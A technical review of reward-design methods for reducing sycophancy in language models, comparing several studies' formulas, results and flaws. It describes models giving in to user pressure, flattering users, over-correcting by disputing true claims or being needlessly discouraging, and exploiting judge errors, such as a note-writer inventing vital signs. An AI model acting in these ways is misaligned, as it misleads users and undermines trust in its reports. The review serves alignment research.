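According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use of ChatGPT, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. The company noted that changing a model's system prompt, as it had done with GPT-4o, affects behaviour less than further training does.

On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better. The faster GPT-5 model, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 0.040. In early tests with real users, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

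These are large improvements, and since sycophancy also fell in real use, the model probably hadn't just learned to handle the test messages. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides this reward, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement the reward caused. OpenAI did not explain whether the score took account of a claim's truth or how much weight it had in training. The card's section on sycophancy also reports no measure of over-correction. The same results could come from a score that penalised only unwarranted agreement or from one that penalised all agreement, including agreement with users who are right.

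Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy had fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6, but that what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. One would expect this pattern if training had pushed the model away from agreement in general, though it could have other causes. The "wet blanket" measure also concerns tone, so it would miss a model that politely told users their true claims were false.

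### When a penalty is enough

When the user's opinion shouldn't affect the response at all, developers can penalise the bias without a record of the correct answer. They can show the model the same poem in two prompts, one in which the user loves it and one in which the user hates it, and penalise differences between the assessments. The rest of the reward would still have to favour accurate feedback, or the model could avoid the penalty by being equally vague both times.

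For factual claims, a constant penalty on agreement is enough if it is larger than the extra reward the model gets for agreeing rather than correcting when the user is wrong, and smaller than the extra reward it gets when the user is right. Such a penalty exists only if the existing reward already favours agreement more strongly when the user is right. A constant penalty might therefore be a reasonable quick fix for a good reward model, provided the developer checks the result on both true and false claims.

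If the gaps overlap, the penalty has to depend on the evidence for each claim. Shapira and colleagues propose applying it only to false claims, which leaves the scores for true claims unchanged. If the reward model already undervalues agreement with true claims, this penalty won't correct that. The same derivation gives a matching bonus for agreeing with true claims, (1/k) × log(m₀ / m₁) when that is positive, which would stop training from making the model dispute them more often.

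With both adjustments, the developer rewards agreement or correction according to the evidence, which requires the same labels as any other reward of that kind. The advantage over a fixed table of rewards is that the reward model's other preferences, such as those for clarity and relevance, would still count. Shapira and colleagues leave to future work whether those preferences would survive real training as well as they do in the proof.

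## Can a reward separate the user's evidence from the user's pressure?

A user's message can contain both evidence and pressure. Pressure is anything that pushes for agreement without bearing on the truth, such as rank, insistence or emotion. A doctor who explains how the body breaks down a drug is giving evidence, but one who says "you should agree with me" because of their profession is applying pressure. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) made this distinction in *Pressure, What Pressure?* and trained models with a reward meant to make them follow the evidence and ignore the pressure. The reward doesn't require anyone to label each claim as valid or invalid, because it compares the model's reply with an answer the model gave without pressure.

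### Pressure independence and evidence responsiveness

The reward is based on two conditions. A model has pressure independence if, given the same question and evidence, each possible reply is as likely with pressure from the user as without it. It has evidence responsiveness if those probabilities change when the evidence is switched to support the opposite answer. In practice, the researchers check whether replies differ in meaning by more than a threshold.

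A model that rejects every claim has pressure independence but not evidence responsiveness. Evidence responsiveness requires only that replies differ when the evidence differs, so a model that always argues against the evidence has both properties. The reward therefore also needs a standard for which reply fits which evidence.

In the paper's worked example, the question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income (UBI). One context, or short summary of evidence, cites a Finnish pilot whose recipients kept working and reported higher wellbeing. The opposing context cites a study in which UBI programmes cut labour supply by 10–15%, and an estimate that paying $1,000 a month would cost $3 trillion a year.

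A simulated user then says that UBI would reduce poverty, with one of three levels of pressure. The user is a student, an economist with years of experience, or a Nobel laureate who adds "Surely you agree?" Each level is paired with each of the two contexts, which makes six prompts. The user always takes the same side, so the evidence supports the user in three prompts and opposes the user in three.

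Before training, a model answers the question once with each context, without user pressure. These two answers are the anchors. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another, checks whether the anchors contradict each other. The researchers drop any question that fails this check after five attempts.

### The five reward terms

The NLI model also scores the replies to the pressured prompts. It compares each reply with the anchor for the context in that prompt. Let E be the probability that the anchor implies the reply, D the probability that the anchor contradicts the reply, and O the probability that the user's opinion implies the reply. H is 1 if the reply contains hedging language and 0 otherwise.

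| Term | Formula | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − D | Always |
| Context fidelity | E | Always |
| Position consistency | E − D | Only when the evidence opposes the user |
| Agreement penalty | −(H + O) | Always |
| Factual correctness | E | Only in mathematics and physics |

The total is a weighted sum. On opinion questions, the weight of the factual term moves to pressure resistance. Mohsin and colleagues did not publish the weights, so the examples here set them all to 1, which makes the total for an opinion question

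E + 2(1 − D) + position consistency − H − O.

Suppose the Nobel laureate praises UBI and the context argues against it. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Reply | E | D | H | O | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Governments shouldn't adopt UBI. It cuts work and costs $3 trillion." | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 3.43 |
| "Both sides have a point." | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| "You're absolutely right about UBI." | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | −1.71 |

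The reply that follows the evidence earns 0.80 + 1.90 + 0.75 − 0.02 = 3.43. The reply that yields to the user does worse on every term. In a group that contained all three replies, GRPO would strongly reinforce the first.

### Training and results

The dataset has 800 questions, 200 each in mathematics, physics, opinion and political science. Training began with supervised fine-tuning on the unpressured answers, followed by GRPO with four replies per prompt. In an early run, the model began giving very short, hedged replies that all earned similar rewards, which left GRPO little to learn from. The researchers fixed this by giving no reward to replies under 60 words and penalising drift from the starting model more heavily.

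The best evidence that the training worked comes from SycophancyEval, a test set from Sharma and colleagues' study of sycophancy. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the rate of sycophancy fell by 15.9 to 16.9 percentage points in all five models tested. The training data contained no prompts of this kind, so the models had learned something more general than how to handle users who claim to be laureates. But the rates after training were still between 53% and 64%. The test also used only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored users altogether would have done well on it.

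Other gains were smaller. Models gave in to "Are you sure?" less often, by 0 to 4 points. Their extra praise for work the user claimed as their own fell by 2 to 7 points. In another test, on Llama-3.1, the pressure came from a story, such as one about a professor's opinion or years spent defending a view. The trained model resisted better in every condition except emotional investment in an opinion, where it did very slightly worse.

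On ELEPHANT, a benchmark for other kinds of sycophancy, Mohsin and colleagues report improvements of 11 to 18 points in excessive validation and indirectness, but none in framing and moral sycophancy. They say the last two require a model to challenge the user's premise, which training it to resist authority does not teach. The paper gives no table for these results.

To see what each term did, the researchers trained Llama-3.1 with one term removed at a time. The table gives four of their measures. Lower is better in the first and last columns, and higher is better in the middle two.

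| Removed | Shift under pressure | Match with anchor | Difference between contexts | Hedging and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0.000 |
| Pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
| Context fidelity | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0.000 |
| Position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0.000 |
| Agreement penalty | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
| Factual correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0.000 |
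| Supervised warm-up | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.201 | 0.093 |

Removing a reward term mostly harms the measure that resembles it. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that each term governs an independent behaviour, but the measures use the same NLI model and nearly the same formulas as the rewards, so some of this pattern follows from how the measures are defined.

The formulas also overlap more than the paper suggests. Factual correctness is the same as context fidelity, E, so adding it just gives E more weight. Position consistency, E − D, equals E + (1 − D) − 1, which is context fidelity plus pressure resistance minus a constant that GRPO cancels. The five terms therefore contain only four signals, and position consistency can affect training only by changing how much the existing signals count when the evidence opposes the user.

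### Problems in the published figures

Some of the numbers can't be right. After training, Llama-3.1 has identical scores on factual and opinion questions for all four measures, to four decimal places, although the two sets of scores differed before training. At least one set of the scores after training is probably a copying error.

The "difference between contexts" measure is an average of probabilities, so it can't be negative. Yet the paper reports values of −0.78 for Llama-3.1 and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 after the supervised warm-up. An appendix defines the same measure as a correlation, which could be negative. The appendix also redefines "match with anchor" as the similarity between replies to opposite contexts, where a high score is bad. If the main results used that definition, Llama-3.1's increase from 0.091 to 0.182 would mean that training made the model less sensitive to evidence.

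Even if the paper's own measures are valid, they leave little room for improvement. Across seven models, the share of replies that kept their stance under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. Llama-3.1's shift under pressure on factual questions was 0.030 before any training and 0.031 at the end. The SycophancyEval results deserve more weight because they don't depend on these measures.

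### When the user is right

The agreement penalty applies in all six prompts, including the three in which the evidence supports the user. If the laureate praises UBI and the context describes the successful Finnish pilot, position consistency is 0 and the total is E + 2(1 − D) − H − O. The probabilities are again invented.

| Reply | E | D | O | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're right, UBI would reduce poverty. People in the pilot kept working." | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
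| "People in the pilot kept working and were less stressed." | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.60 |
| "No, governments shouldn't adopt UBI." | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Contradicting the user still scores lowest, and would score higher than agreeing only if the penalty had about 2.9 times the weight of the other terms. But the highest-scoring reply now reports the evidence without telling the user that they are right. The penalty discourages warranted agreement, much like the blanket penalties discussed earlier. An easy fix would be to count O only when the evidence opposes the user. The first two replies would then tie at 2.70.

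In practice, O may have little effect. When Mohsin and colleagues tested their measures on artificial replies that always asserted the user's opinion, the hedging and agreement measure averaged only 0.0083, possibly because the formula checks whether the opinion implies the whole reply, and a reply that adds anything goes beyond the opinion. If O is usually near zero, its penalty does little to discourage either warranted agreement or capitulation, and the term mainly discourages hedges.

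The claim about UBI is contested, so a good reply would present both sides, but this reward discourages hedging and counts "the evidence is mixed" as a hedge. It also can't distinguish weak evidence from strong evidence, so it encourages the model to adopt whatever position the context supports, whether the context describes one pilot or a hundred trials.

### When the anchor is wrong

The anchor is what the model said without pressure. Suppose a model wrongly answers that 18 − 12 is 5, and the user says it is 6. The reply "6" contradicts the anchor and repeats the user's opinion, so it scores badly on every term, while "5" gets the highest score. The factual term doesn't correct this, because it compares the reply with the same wrong anchor.

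Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor is not a truth label, which is why they can use the method on questions without an answer key. Giving the model relevant evidence when it produces the anchor reduces the risk that the anchor is wrong. But when a mathematical question has a single right answer and two contexts support opposite answers, at least one of them must support a wrong answer. The reward then trains the model to follow the context it was given, which may not lead to the right answer.

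Consistency training, a related method, teaches a model to behave the same way with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a user's guess, using the model's own responses as the target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, found that it made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to such cues.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, then tested four versions of the method on two small models, using both right and wrong cues. Right cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. In one version, they also made the training targets depend on whether the cue was right, but this mostly weakened the whole effect. They cite another experiment in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic, as one would expect if the anchor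 itself is sycophantic.

The training by Mohsin and colleagues may be more selective, because half of its prompts contain evidence that supports the user. They did not measure how often the trained models accept a correct suggestion, so we can't tell from their results whether it is.

### Using an answer key instead of an anchor

When the right answers are known, a developer can reward them directly and make the pressure useless for predicting them. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on multiple-choice questions that included a made-up consensus, such as "90% of people choose X". The consensus was right half the time.

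A right answer earns 1 point. When the consensus is wrong, the model also earns a bonus g for answering correctly and loses g for following the consensus. When the consensus is right, the model loses h for a wrong answer but gets no bonus for a right one. The model also earns a small reward for using the required format.

The penalties can still tilt the model against the crowd. Suppose there are two options, and let s be the chance that the crowd's option is right, judging from the question alone. Following the crowd earns s − (1 − s)g on average, and choosing the other option earns (1 − s)(1 + g) − sh. Following is better when

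s > (1 + 2g) / (2 + 2g + h).

If g and h are both 0.5, the model should agree with the crowd only when it is more than 57% sure that the crowd is right. The threshold is 50% only if h is twice g. These thresholds also apply during training because this version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

With a wrong consensus in the prompt, training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 70.1% to 83.3%. Wang and colleagues also tested correct suggestions. On 246 validation questions, they added a claim that research supports one of the answers, a type of pressure absent from training. Accuracy rose from 69.5% to 89.4% when the claim was correct and from 60.5% to 74.0% when it was wrong, so the gap between the two cases widened from 9 to 15 points. The wider gap could be chance in a set this small, but it isn't evidence that the model had stopped being swayed by authority.

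### Testimony as evidence

All the designs so far treat the user's rank as irrelevant. But if a user really is an economist who has studied welfare policy for years, they are probably more likely than most people to be right about UBI, so their opinion is evidence even if they give no reasons.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, give a rule for how much such testimony should count when a question has two possible answers. Let p be the model's confidence in its own answer and r the chance that the source is right. If the source independently gives the other answer, Bayes' rule changes the odds on the model's answer from p / (1 − p) to

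p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r.

The model should switch answers only if the source's probability of being right, r, is greater than the model's confidence in its own answer, p. If the model is 70% sure, its confidence should fall to 21% when a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees, and to 61% when the source is right 60% of the time. A source that is right half the time should not change the model's confidence.

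This makes strict pressure independence wrong in principle, though it can be a good approximation. Anyone can claim to be a Nobel laureate. Suppose only 20% of the people who claim some expertise have it, that they are right 90% of the time, and that the rest are right half the time. People who claim expertise are then right 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% of the time, and the model that began 70% sure should drop only to 63% and keep its answer. The testimony also adds little if the expert relies on studies the model has already seen. It counts for much more when the user knows something the model can't, such as what an engineer saw inside a machine.

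A reward can teach a model to weigh testimony only if the reward depends on the source's reliability. Yang and Yeung trained Qwen2.5-7B on preference pairs that rewarded it for resisting bare pressure and for accepting testimony, whether or not the source was reliable. They then varied how much weight the training put on accepting testimony.

| Weight on accepting testimony | Accepts a reliable source | Rejects an unreliable source |
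|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% |
| No training | 67% | 52% |

No weighting made the model good at both. At a weight of 0.5, the trained models separated the two kinds of source less well than the untrained model did. The researchers argue that the reward designed by Mohsin and colleagues has the same weakness when used alone. That reward favors the same reply whether the source is a student, an economist or a laureate, so training does not reward the model for telling a better source from a worse one.

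Yang and Yeung then used DPO on examples in which the source stated its reliability and the right choice followed their rule. The model made the right choice 84% of the time, up from 64% before training, and it required a more reliable source when it was more confident in its own answer. Supervised training on the same target answers reached only 50%. In a test with credentials, the trained model kept its answer 85% of the time against a senior expert with a stated accuracy of 50%, compared with 44% for the untrained model.

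However, the model relied on the reliability stated in the testimony, even when that conflicted with a separate audit. A user could therefore influence it by claiming to be right 95% of the time. A real user's accuracy rate is also rarely known, so a developer would have to estimate it or teach the model to do so.

In a companion paper, *Resist and Update* (2026), Yang and Yeung intervened on the model's activations instead of changing its reward. They kept the parts of the activations that affect the model's reported answer close to their values without pressure. The model then resisted pressure while still responding to evidence. The training methods they tested for comparison did not achieve this.

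### How models weigh sources now

Models already give more weight to testimony that seems more reliable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested four frontier models on questions they answered correctly without help, then added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt gave the source a better track record. They also adopted it more often when the claim came from an expert, reference work or lookup tool than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

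An unsupported claim from the user influenced the models more than the same claim from a neutral third party, so they did favour the user somewhat. But telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. This suggests that factual sycophancy comes partly from misjudging how strong a claim is as evidence, and not only from trying to please the user.

Training a model to ignore users may also make it ignore good sources. In a test where half the suggestions were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the same suggestions came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5, the less sycophantic model, also accepted reliable corrections much less often, and the researchers found that sycophancy and accepting such corrections depend on some of the same weights. They leave open how much a claim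 of expertise should count, since this depends on the model's role and the stakes.

Models judge evidence poorly even without pressure from a user. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models a biological hypothesis and up to 16 related experimental results, with no user opinion, and asked them to estimate the probability that the hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tended to rank true hypotheses above false ones, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. Models also changed their estimates too much in response to individual results, and the order of the results affected their conclusions.

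These errors would carry over into any anchor a model produces from a set of documents. Igoe and colleagues reduced them by training a Qwen3 model with a reward based on the Brier score. The model's Brier score fell below 0.25 in all three areas of biology they studied. A version trained on two of the areas with a related scoring rule kept some of its calibration in the third but lost its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. A developer might therefore need to train a model on evidence from each field in which it judges users' claims.

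### Choosing to counter, ask or adapt

When a model doesn't know how much a user's word is worth, it can ask. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, trained models to choose explicitly between three actions before replying. They can counter the user's claim, ask a clarifying question, or align with the user. The reward is

η × accuracy − α × questions − β × counters − γ × agreement.

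Accuracy counts only when there is a right answer. The penalty for countering applies only when the user has expressed no opinion, and the penalty for agreement applies only when the user has suggested an answer. Suppose η is 1, α is 0.25 and γ is 0.75.

| User's suggestion | Model's behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Counters with the right answer | 1 |
| Wrong | Asks one question, then counters correctly | 0.75 |
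| Wrong | Agrees | −0.75 |
| Right | Agrees | 0.25 |
| Right | Counters with a wrong answer | 0 |

The last two rows are hypothetical because the suggested answer was always wrong in the tasks that had an answer key. A model could therefore do well on those tasks by disagreeing with every suggestion. The formula would also discourage warranted agreement. The training settings allowed γ to be larger than η, in which case agreeing with a user who is right would earn less than giving a wrong answer.

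For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 simulated conversations, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward, and fine-tuned the model on the best conversation that used that sequence. They varied the four coefficients during training, then trained a second component to choose coefficients based on the user's message. Its training examples used whichever coefficients had produced the highest reward. This is a questionable target, because lowering a penalty raises the reward without improving the reply. On a question with no right answer, setting γ to 0 removes the penalty for agreeing, and with the other penalties also at 0, the model gets the highest possible reward even if it endorses everything the user says.

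Training still reduced how often models followed misleading suggestions. For Llama-3-8B, the rate fell from 44% to 12% on general-knowledge questions and from 56% to 14% on arithmetic problems. It fell from 89% to 29% on questions of philosophy, politics and language research with no agreed answer. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions with misleading suggestions rose from 44.8% to 64.5%. A version trained with DPO reached 61.4%, but its preference pairs contrasted correct and faulty proofs, so it was not a strong test of how well DPO can reduce sycophancy.

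The coefficients changed the model's behaviour, though not always as intended. On questions with false premises, the model aligned with the user first in 84% of cases when α and γ were both 0, and countered first in 84% when both were high. But it asked a question first in only 6% of cases when asking carried no penalty, compared with 72% when asking carried a low penalty.

Asking users for their reasons could help a model separate evidence from pressure. For example, an economist who is asked why UBI would reduce poverty may cite a study that the model can assess. The model had little opportunity to learn this in Ranaldi and Pucci's training, because the simulated user answered clarifying questions from templates. On the factual tasks, the user was also defending a wrong answer, so none of its replies could have given the model a good reason to agree.

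## What happens when the judge of the evidence is wrong?

A reward based on the evidence requires a judge of that evidence, which in open conversation is usually an LLM. Every judge makes mistakes, and the harm depends on which responses it gets wrong and how strongly training optimises for its scores.

### The mistakes of one grader

The LLM judge used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues matched the majority view of three researchers on 275 of 299 responses. The table gives the full counts.

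| | Researchers: unwarranted agreement | Researchers: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the response | 131 | 24 |
| Judge does not flag it | 0 | 144 |

The judge caught every case of unwarranted agreement, so all its mistakes were false alarms. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that its error rate was higher where the researchers were split, but 18 of the 24 false alarms were on responses that all three researchers considered acceptable. The researchers had discussed their conflicting cases before settling on final labels, so some of that unanimity came from the discussion.

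In a second test, five experts agreed on labels for 99 other conversations. The judge matched their labels in 92.9% of the conversations when it only had to decide whether the response contained unwarranted agreement, and in 88.9% when it also had to tell over-correction from an acceptable response. It therefore confused over-correction with an acceptable response in at least four conversations.

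The researchers used this judge to measure sycophancy, not to train models, so its effects as a training penalty are inferred. Its false alarms would push a model to challenge users too much, and they would make up a growing share of the penalties as training reduced unwarranted agreement. In the first test, 44% of the responses were unwarranted agreement, so 85% of the flags were right. If training cut that share to 5% and the judge still flagged one acceptable response in seven, then out of 1,000 responses it would flag the 50 bad ones and about 136 acceptable ones. Nearly three-quarters of the penalties would be mistakes.

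### How optimisation finds a judge's errors

A judge's accuracy on a sample of ordinary responses can be a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward, because training changes the responses it has to judge. If the judge overrates a rare kind of response, training makes that kind common.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, demonstrated this with sycophancy. They asked a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer, and allowed only two replies, the right answer and the user's. The model chose the wrong one 3.1% of the time. The judge was the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user.

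The researchers then calculated the effect of training against this judge, using the earlier rule that multiplies each response's probability by e^(k × reward). At k = 4, the error rate rose from 3.1% to 37.7%. For example, if a question's wrong answer starts with a probability of 3.1% and scores 0.75 points more than the right one, its odds are multiplied by e³, or about 20, and its probability rises to 39%.

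The usual safeguard is to have people label a sample of the model's responses and correct the judge where its ratings differ from their labels. The judge overrated wrong answers, but 97% of the model's responses were right, so only about 8 of the first 256 labels would be for wrong answers. After 256 labels, the error rate was still above 33%.

The researchers' remedy, envelope sampling, chooses responses to label that training might make common. It starts from the policy that training against the current judge would produce. For each response, it then finds the highest probability that training could give it under any reward within a set amount of the judge's. These probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, determine how often to sample each response.

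Suppose training against the judge would give the wrong answer a probability of 38% and the right one 62%, and the judge's errors could change the odds by a factor of up to 55. The probability could then be as high as 97% for the wrong answer and 99% for the right one. When these two limits are rescaled to add up to 100%, each answer gets about half of the labels.

| | Ordinary sampling | Envelope sampling |
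|---|---|---|
| Labels that fall on wrong answers | about 3% | about 50% |
| Error rate after 256 labels | above 33% | 2.1% |
| Error rate after labelling 58 different answers | 36.9% | 19.4% |
| Draws needed to label all 116 answers | over 14,000 | about 450 |

With envelope sampling, 256 labels brought the error rate below the model's original 3.1%. The third row shows that the advantage doesn't come only from avoiding duplicates. Almost all of the first 58 different labels from ordinary sampling are for right answers, and correcting the judge's scores on those helps little while the judge still overrates wrong answers.

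Dandapanthula and colleagues found the extra step necessary when a judge overrates several kinds of bad response by different amounts. Without that step, the labeled responses all come from the policy that training on the judge's scores would produce. That policy mostly gives the most overrated kind, so the labels can miss the others.

The sycophancy experiment clearly shows the mechanism, but it was an easy test of the remedy. The researchers calculated the effect of training instead of training a model, each question had only two possible answers, and they had told the judge to favour agreement. A judge with a sensible rubric would probably have a smaller and less uniform bias. The method also assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the judge's, which a developer usually can't check.

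A second experiment did involve training, using DPO on a model that wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A judge scored the notes for completeness, but it overrated notes that invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Another model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. The share of clinical notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from ordinary sampling, but fell to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. A stronger language model supplied the labels in place of physicians, so the result shows that the corrected judge agreed more closely with that model, but not that doctors would have approved of the notes.

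The sycophancy test did not look for over-correction, because the user was wrong in every question. The same reasoning should apply to over-correction. A model may rarely contradict users who are right, in which case ordinary samples would contain few of the contradictions that a judge might overrate. A developer should therefore look for the judge's errors on both true and false claims, among the responses that training against the judge would favour.

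### Keeping a judge's probabilities honest

Another approach is to make the judge's scores reflect how likely it is to be right. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), the judge reads a problem and a response, without an answer key, and reports the probability that the final answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the judge.

The method corrects the judge in two steps. Language models often favour an option because of where it appears in a list, so the judge answers once with "correct" listed first and once with "incorrect" first, and the method averages the two probabilities. It then adjusts the average p with the formula

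reward = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b),

where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier. The researchers chose the two constants, a and b, to fit 1,024 labelled responses from other models, then kept them fixed during training. Suppose the two orders give 0.9 and 0.7, which average to 0.8. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.89 and the reward is 0.71.

They used this reward to train a small Qwen model on mathematics, with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems.

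| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same language model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with the calibrated judge worked as well as training with the answer key, and training with the random reward had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the judge's information and not from the training procedure alone. The calibrated judge's advantage over the ordinary judge was within the noise of a single run, but the two differed more clearly in calibration. On the responses the model produced during training, the average calibration error was 0.074 for the calibrated judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one. The average reward the calibrated judge gave also stayed slightly below the model's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the model had learned to exploit the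 judge's errors.

The calibration was less reliable on harder material. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems the model mostly failed, the judge gave responses an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. The trained model scored 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key, though this gap was also within the noise. In a separate test on code, answers the judge scored above 0.9 before calibration were right only 74% of the time.

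All the reinforcement learning was on mathematics, with no user offering an opinion, so it is unclear how well the method would resist sycophancy. The calibration step may not help much, because the formula never changes the order of the scores as long as a is positive. If a judge rates "You're right" above a correction because the user sounds confident, it will still do so after calibration. Averaging over the order of the options can change a ranking, but it addresses a different bias. A developer could at least detect the problem by measuring calibration separately on claims where the user is right and claims where the user is wrong. A judge that is 80% confident in both cases might be right 95% of the time when the user is right and 65% when the user is wrong, and still look perfectly calibrated overall.

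### Paying for surprisingly common answers

All of these corrections need some labelled examples. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested a reward that works without them. The reward adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the psychologist Dražen Prelec designed for surveys whose answers nobody can check.

For each true-or-false question, the model produces a group of responses. Each response gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". The reward is the sum of two scores:

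- The information score is log(actual share / predicted share) for the answer given. The actual share is the fraction of the group that gave this answer, and the predicted share is the geometric mean of the group's predictions for it.
- The prediction score is 0 if the response predicted the group's answers exactly, and falls below 0 as the prediction gets worse.

An answer therefore scores higher when it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. Out of ten responses, four agree by answering "true" and six answer "false". If all ten predicted that 60% would answer "true", the information score is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 for agreeing and log(0.6/0.4) = +0.41 for disagreeing. The prediction score is −0.08 for all ten. The next table gives the total scores for this case and for one in which all ten predicted that 20% would answer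 "true".

| Response | Everyone predicts 60% "true" | Everyone predicts 20% "true" |
|---|---|---|
| "True" (agrees with the user) | −0.49 | +0.59 |
| "False" (corrects the user) | +0.32 | −0.39 |

The claim is false and the answers are the same in both columns, but the reward favours agreement in the second. The predictions determine whether the reward favours the correction, and the prediction score is meant to keep them accurate.

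The case for honesty rests on a model of how respondents think. Each respondent's own opinion is evidence about what others believe, so people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people expect it to be. A respondent's real opinion is then a good bet to turn out more common than the group predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues make three assumptions to apply this to a language model:

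- The responses behave like people who share the same background beliefs, each with a private opinion drawn at random from what the model really believes.
- Each opinion is informative about the others.
- Sycophancy affects only the answer, so that each response has some fixed chance of repeating the user's view and otherwise gives its private opinion.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. A user's statement is part of the prompt and may change the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. If so, the model's "private opinion" would be biased towards the user, and that bias would count as honest under the reward.

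### What the theorems prove

Under these assumptions, the paper proves that a response does best by predicting the group's answers honestly. It also proves that, in a large enough group, repeating the user's view earns less on average than answering honestly, even if some of the other responses are sycophantic. Finally, it proves that the group can't raise its information score by agreeing on some other way of answering.

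The second result is an average over many questions, and sycophancy earns a higher reward on some of them. In the paper's example, the group predicts about 50% for each answer. The table gives the information scores when the user's view matches 90% of the model's honest opinions and when it matches 10%.

| Honest opinions that match the user's | Always repeat the user's view | Answer honestly |
|---|---|---|
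| 90% | +0.59 | +0.37 |
| 10% | −1.61 | +0.37 |

If the two kinds of question were equally common, always agreeing would average −0.51 and honesty +0.37. Mytsyk and colleagues note that sycophancy scores higher only on questions where the model already mostly believes the user, so agreeing loses little. But a training set with too many such questions could still reward sycophancy.

The theorems also compare rewards without showing how training on them changes the model, so they don't prove that GRPO makes it less sycophantic. The results about sycophancy and coordination concern very large groups, while the experiments used groups of 64. If every response confidently agrees with the user and predicts that all the others will too, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. A group in which every response reports the opposite of its opinion would also get as much reward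 as an honest one, although a model that starts out mostly honest is unlikely to learn to do this.

The reward also doesn't favour the truth over the model's beliefs. If a user correctly disputes a model's mistaken belief, the reward will on average favour keeping the mistake. Mohsin and colleagues' anchors have the same weakness.

### What happened in training

In the main experiment, the researchers trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 800 true-or-false questions, each paired with a user's opinion. They then asked it 100 new questions with and without the opinion and counted how often the answer changed. The share of answers that changed fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without it fell by 2 points, which is too small to mean much with 100 questions.

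| Training method | Uses answer key? | Answers that change | Gain in accuracy with the opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23% | – |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | No | 4% | +13 |
| GRPO, reward for right answers | Yes | 5% | +17 |
| Supervised training on synthetic opinions | Yes | 1% | +22 |

A gain of 22 points requires a starting accuracy of 78% or less, so the gains don't all start from the same level.

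The Bayesian Truth Serum reward reduced sycophancy about as much as a reward for right answers, without using an answer key. Supervised training did slightly better with about one-eightieth of the compute, so a developer who has an answer key has little reason to use the Bayesian Truth Serum.

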